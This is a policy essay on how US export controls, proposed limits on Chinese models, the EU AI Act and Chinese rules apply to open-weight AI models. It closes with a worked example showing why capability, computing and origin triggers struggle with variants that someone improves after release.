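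Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if training had used more than 10^26 calculations, and BIS would normally have refused, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule made exceptions for organisations from a list of favoured countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the rule also covered models made abroad with controlled American chips, and that a model remained controlled even if it was fine-tuned or its weights were stored in a less precise format.

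BIS set conditions for data centres that wanted general permission to receive advanced chips. One required them to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to a controlled model. If someone could extract the whole model file within six months, the data centre had to restrict access to a narrow, closely checked programming interface. For a file of 1.3 terabytes, the size of DeepSeek's V3, that threshold would be about 82 kilobytes a second. This measure would have made theft harder regardless of how the developer had obtained the model.

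The intentional publication of weights was also exempt from all the conditions. A company could therefore have needed a licence to give a closed model to one foreign customer, but not to put the same file on a public website, where that customer could download it. The exemption protected open research but prevented the rule from addressing premise 5.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). The rule formally remained in place until a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removed most of it, including its classification for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

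The government can still try to control a particular model, as it did with Fable and Mythos, but the legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Similarly, a foreign customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the model. According to Just Security, the question of whether export controls apply to such outputs is largely unaddressed.

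Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers have lost control of the files, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many users have to pass through and that a government can supervise. Chips are a better chokepoint than downloading, which is a poor one because anyone with a copy of a model can pass it on. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and nobody can copy them like a file.

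### Controls on chips

The November rule that ended the old control on weights also tightened control over chips. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule restricts this by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The requirement also applies to data centres that already have the chips. The rule adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has US headquarters.

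The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This is roughly 760 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But it is more than enough for the search in the opening case, since Gan and Isola needed only 200 chips for theirs. Chip controls can therefore hinder a state trying to train a secret frontier model, but they can't do much about a small group trying to improve a public one.

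Chip controls are among the few policies that can affect an unpublished foreign model. Rules about release don't affect a developer that never publishes or sells its model, but the developer still needs computing power to train it. This makes chip controls most relevant to Dario Amodei's fear of a powerful model trained in secret in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may lack the authority for parts of the rule. It had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed, and WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. There also seems to have been disagreement within the government. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Data centres that already serve companies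 covered by the rule must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

American policy on direct chip sales to China has been less strict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted shipments to China of its H200, one of the chips involved. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

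### Limits on Chinese models

Several proposals depend on a model's country of origin. The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In 2025 it considered letting companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios reports that officials also discussed an advisory against using Chinese models, supply-chain restrictions on them, and adding their developers to the Entity List, which would prevent American companies from dealing with those developers without a licence.

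Complaints about distillation have made such measures more likely. In August, Axios reported that senior officials had become more vocal about what they regard as theft through distillation and might use these measures in response. Sanctions for distillation would penalize developers for how they trained a model, even a harmless one, and would not cover a dangerous model that a company had trained entirely on its own data.

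The November report by congressional Republicans and the House committee on China differs in emphasis, recommending support for American open-weight models. The committee has reason to want an alternative to Chinese models, since banning them would deprive law-abiding American companies of many of the strongest open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

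Amodei's objection to a ban on business use also applies to these measures, because a criminal would ignore them and could download the same model through a server in another country. Limits based on where a model comes from make more sense against other risks, such as a backdoor in a model that an American company uses in its products.

### Congress and the White House accord

Legislation could replace the voluntary system. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is being rewritten. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These duties could matter for unreleased models, because companies may use their strongest systems internally before releasing them.

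Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their plans include investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how the administration approved chip exports. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. With that power, the government could halt a hosted model at any time but an open-weight model only before publication.

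Other proposals favour openness. One is a bill called the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Another, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, would protect companies from antitrust law in return for releasing models on a schedule. If a company had to publish each model's weights 18 months after finishing it, defenders would know when the public, including attackers, would get the model, and could prepare for that date. The schedule would need to allow exceptions for models that were still dangerous after 18 months.

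The White House currently relies partly on a voluntary accord on internal controls, signed by six companies including Meta and NVIDIA. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor inside a company could notice an unusually capable model that the company does not plan to release, which the August framework cannot do. However, the accord covers only its signers.

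### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the model is open or closed and wherever the provider is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, follow a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

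This exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2025. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it used fewer calculations but has comparable capabilities or effects. The provider then has to run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model against theft. It also has to report serious incidents to regulators. Axios contrasts this duty with the American framework, which lacks a public reporting standard.

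The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this power is much weaker over published weights than over a hosted model.

A developer that meets the Act's duties can publish a model above the threshold without the Commission's prior approval. The rules for providers don't apply to an intruder's private model, because it isn't on the market.

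Someone who modifies a model can become its provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating them as one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor would probably count as the provider of Composer 2, since it appears to have used far more computing than Moonshot used for the original. A random search for a better variant would use far less than a third.

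### China

China's government has encouraged open models. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source communities and projects, and companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published some of the strongest open-weight models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, including secret models.

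In December 2026, DeepSeek introduced a policy that lets it withhold weights that are too dangerous. The policy is a company rule rather than a law, so DeepSeek can change it. But if other Chinese developers adopted similar policies, the supply of strong public models could shrink more than under any measure the US government is considering, because so many of the best ones come from China.

### Capability, computing and origin as triggers

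These laws and proposals use three main triggers: what a model can do, how much computing went into it, and who made it. All three are hard to apply to a model that someone improves after release.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model with 100 billion weights, trained with 5.4 × 10^24 calculations. It can break into 20 of 100 test systems. A criminal group makes 3,000 random variants and tests each on 200 problems, with about 1,000 tokens for each answer. The best variant breaks into 45 systems. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per weight for each token, so the search needs

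3,000 × 200 × 1,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^20 calculations

This is about 1/45,000 of the computing used for the original model. The table applies one rule of each kind, an invented capability threshold and the EU's computing threshold.

| Trigger | Published model | Secret variant |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: breaks into at least 40 of 100 systems | Below the threshold, with 20 | Above it, with 45, but no official can test it |
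| Computing: more than 10^25 calculations | Below the threshold | Still below it |
| Origin: made by a Chinese company | Covered | Covered in principle, but no official knows it exists |

Developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed a computing threshold. A threshold can also catch large derivatives. If Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, and that base model accounted for a quarter of the total for Cursor's Composer 2, then Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the EU threshold, while Kimi K2.5 was below it. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to an improvement that came from luck. A threshold can also miss a small specialised model, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with fewer calculations.

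The Diffusion Rule's limit on fine-tuning had the same weakness. It let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the computing used to train it originally. For a model just above the threshold, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, more than four times Epoch's estimate for the whole training of Kimi K2.5.

A model's country of origin is easy to check if the developer is known, but it has the least to do with this danger. If an American company had published the same model, the group could have found the same variant, and a rule against Chinese models would not have applied. Origin is also harder to check when a company builds on a foreign model without saying so, as Cursor did at first.

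Of the three triggers, only capability measures the danger directly. Its weakness is that officials would test the model before release, when it scored 20, and the group would find the variant afterwards. A threshold of 15 would leave a margin of safety and cover the original model, but it would also cover many models that nobody ever turns into anything dangerous.

Rules can combine triggers. The EU starts with the computing used to train a model and lets the Commission add models based on capability, so it does not have to test every small model. Officials could also repeat the tests after release, using fine-tuning and random searches like the group's. This would revive the NTIA's idea of monitoring open-weight models. The government could no longer withdraw a public model, but it could warn defenders that the model had more dangerous variants than its developer had found.
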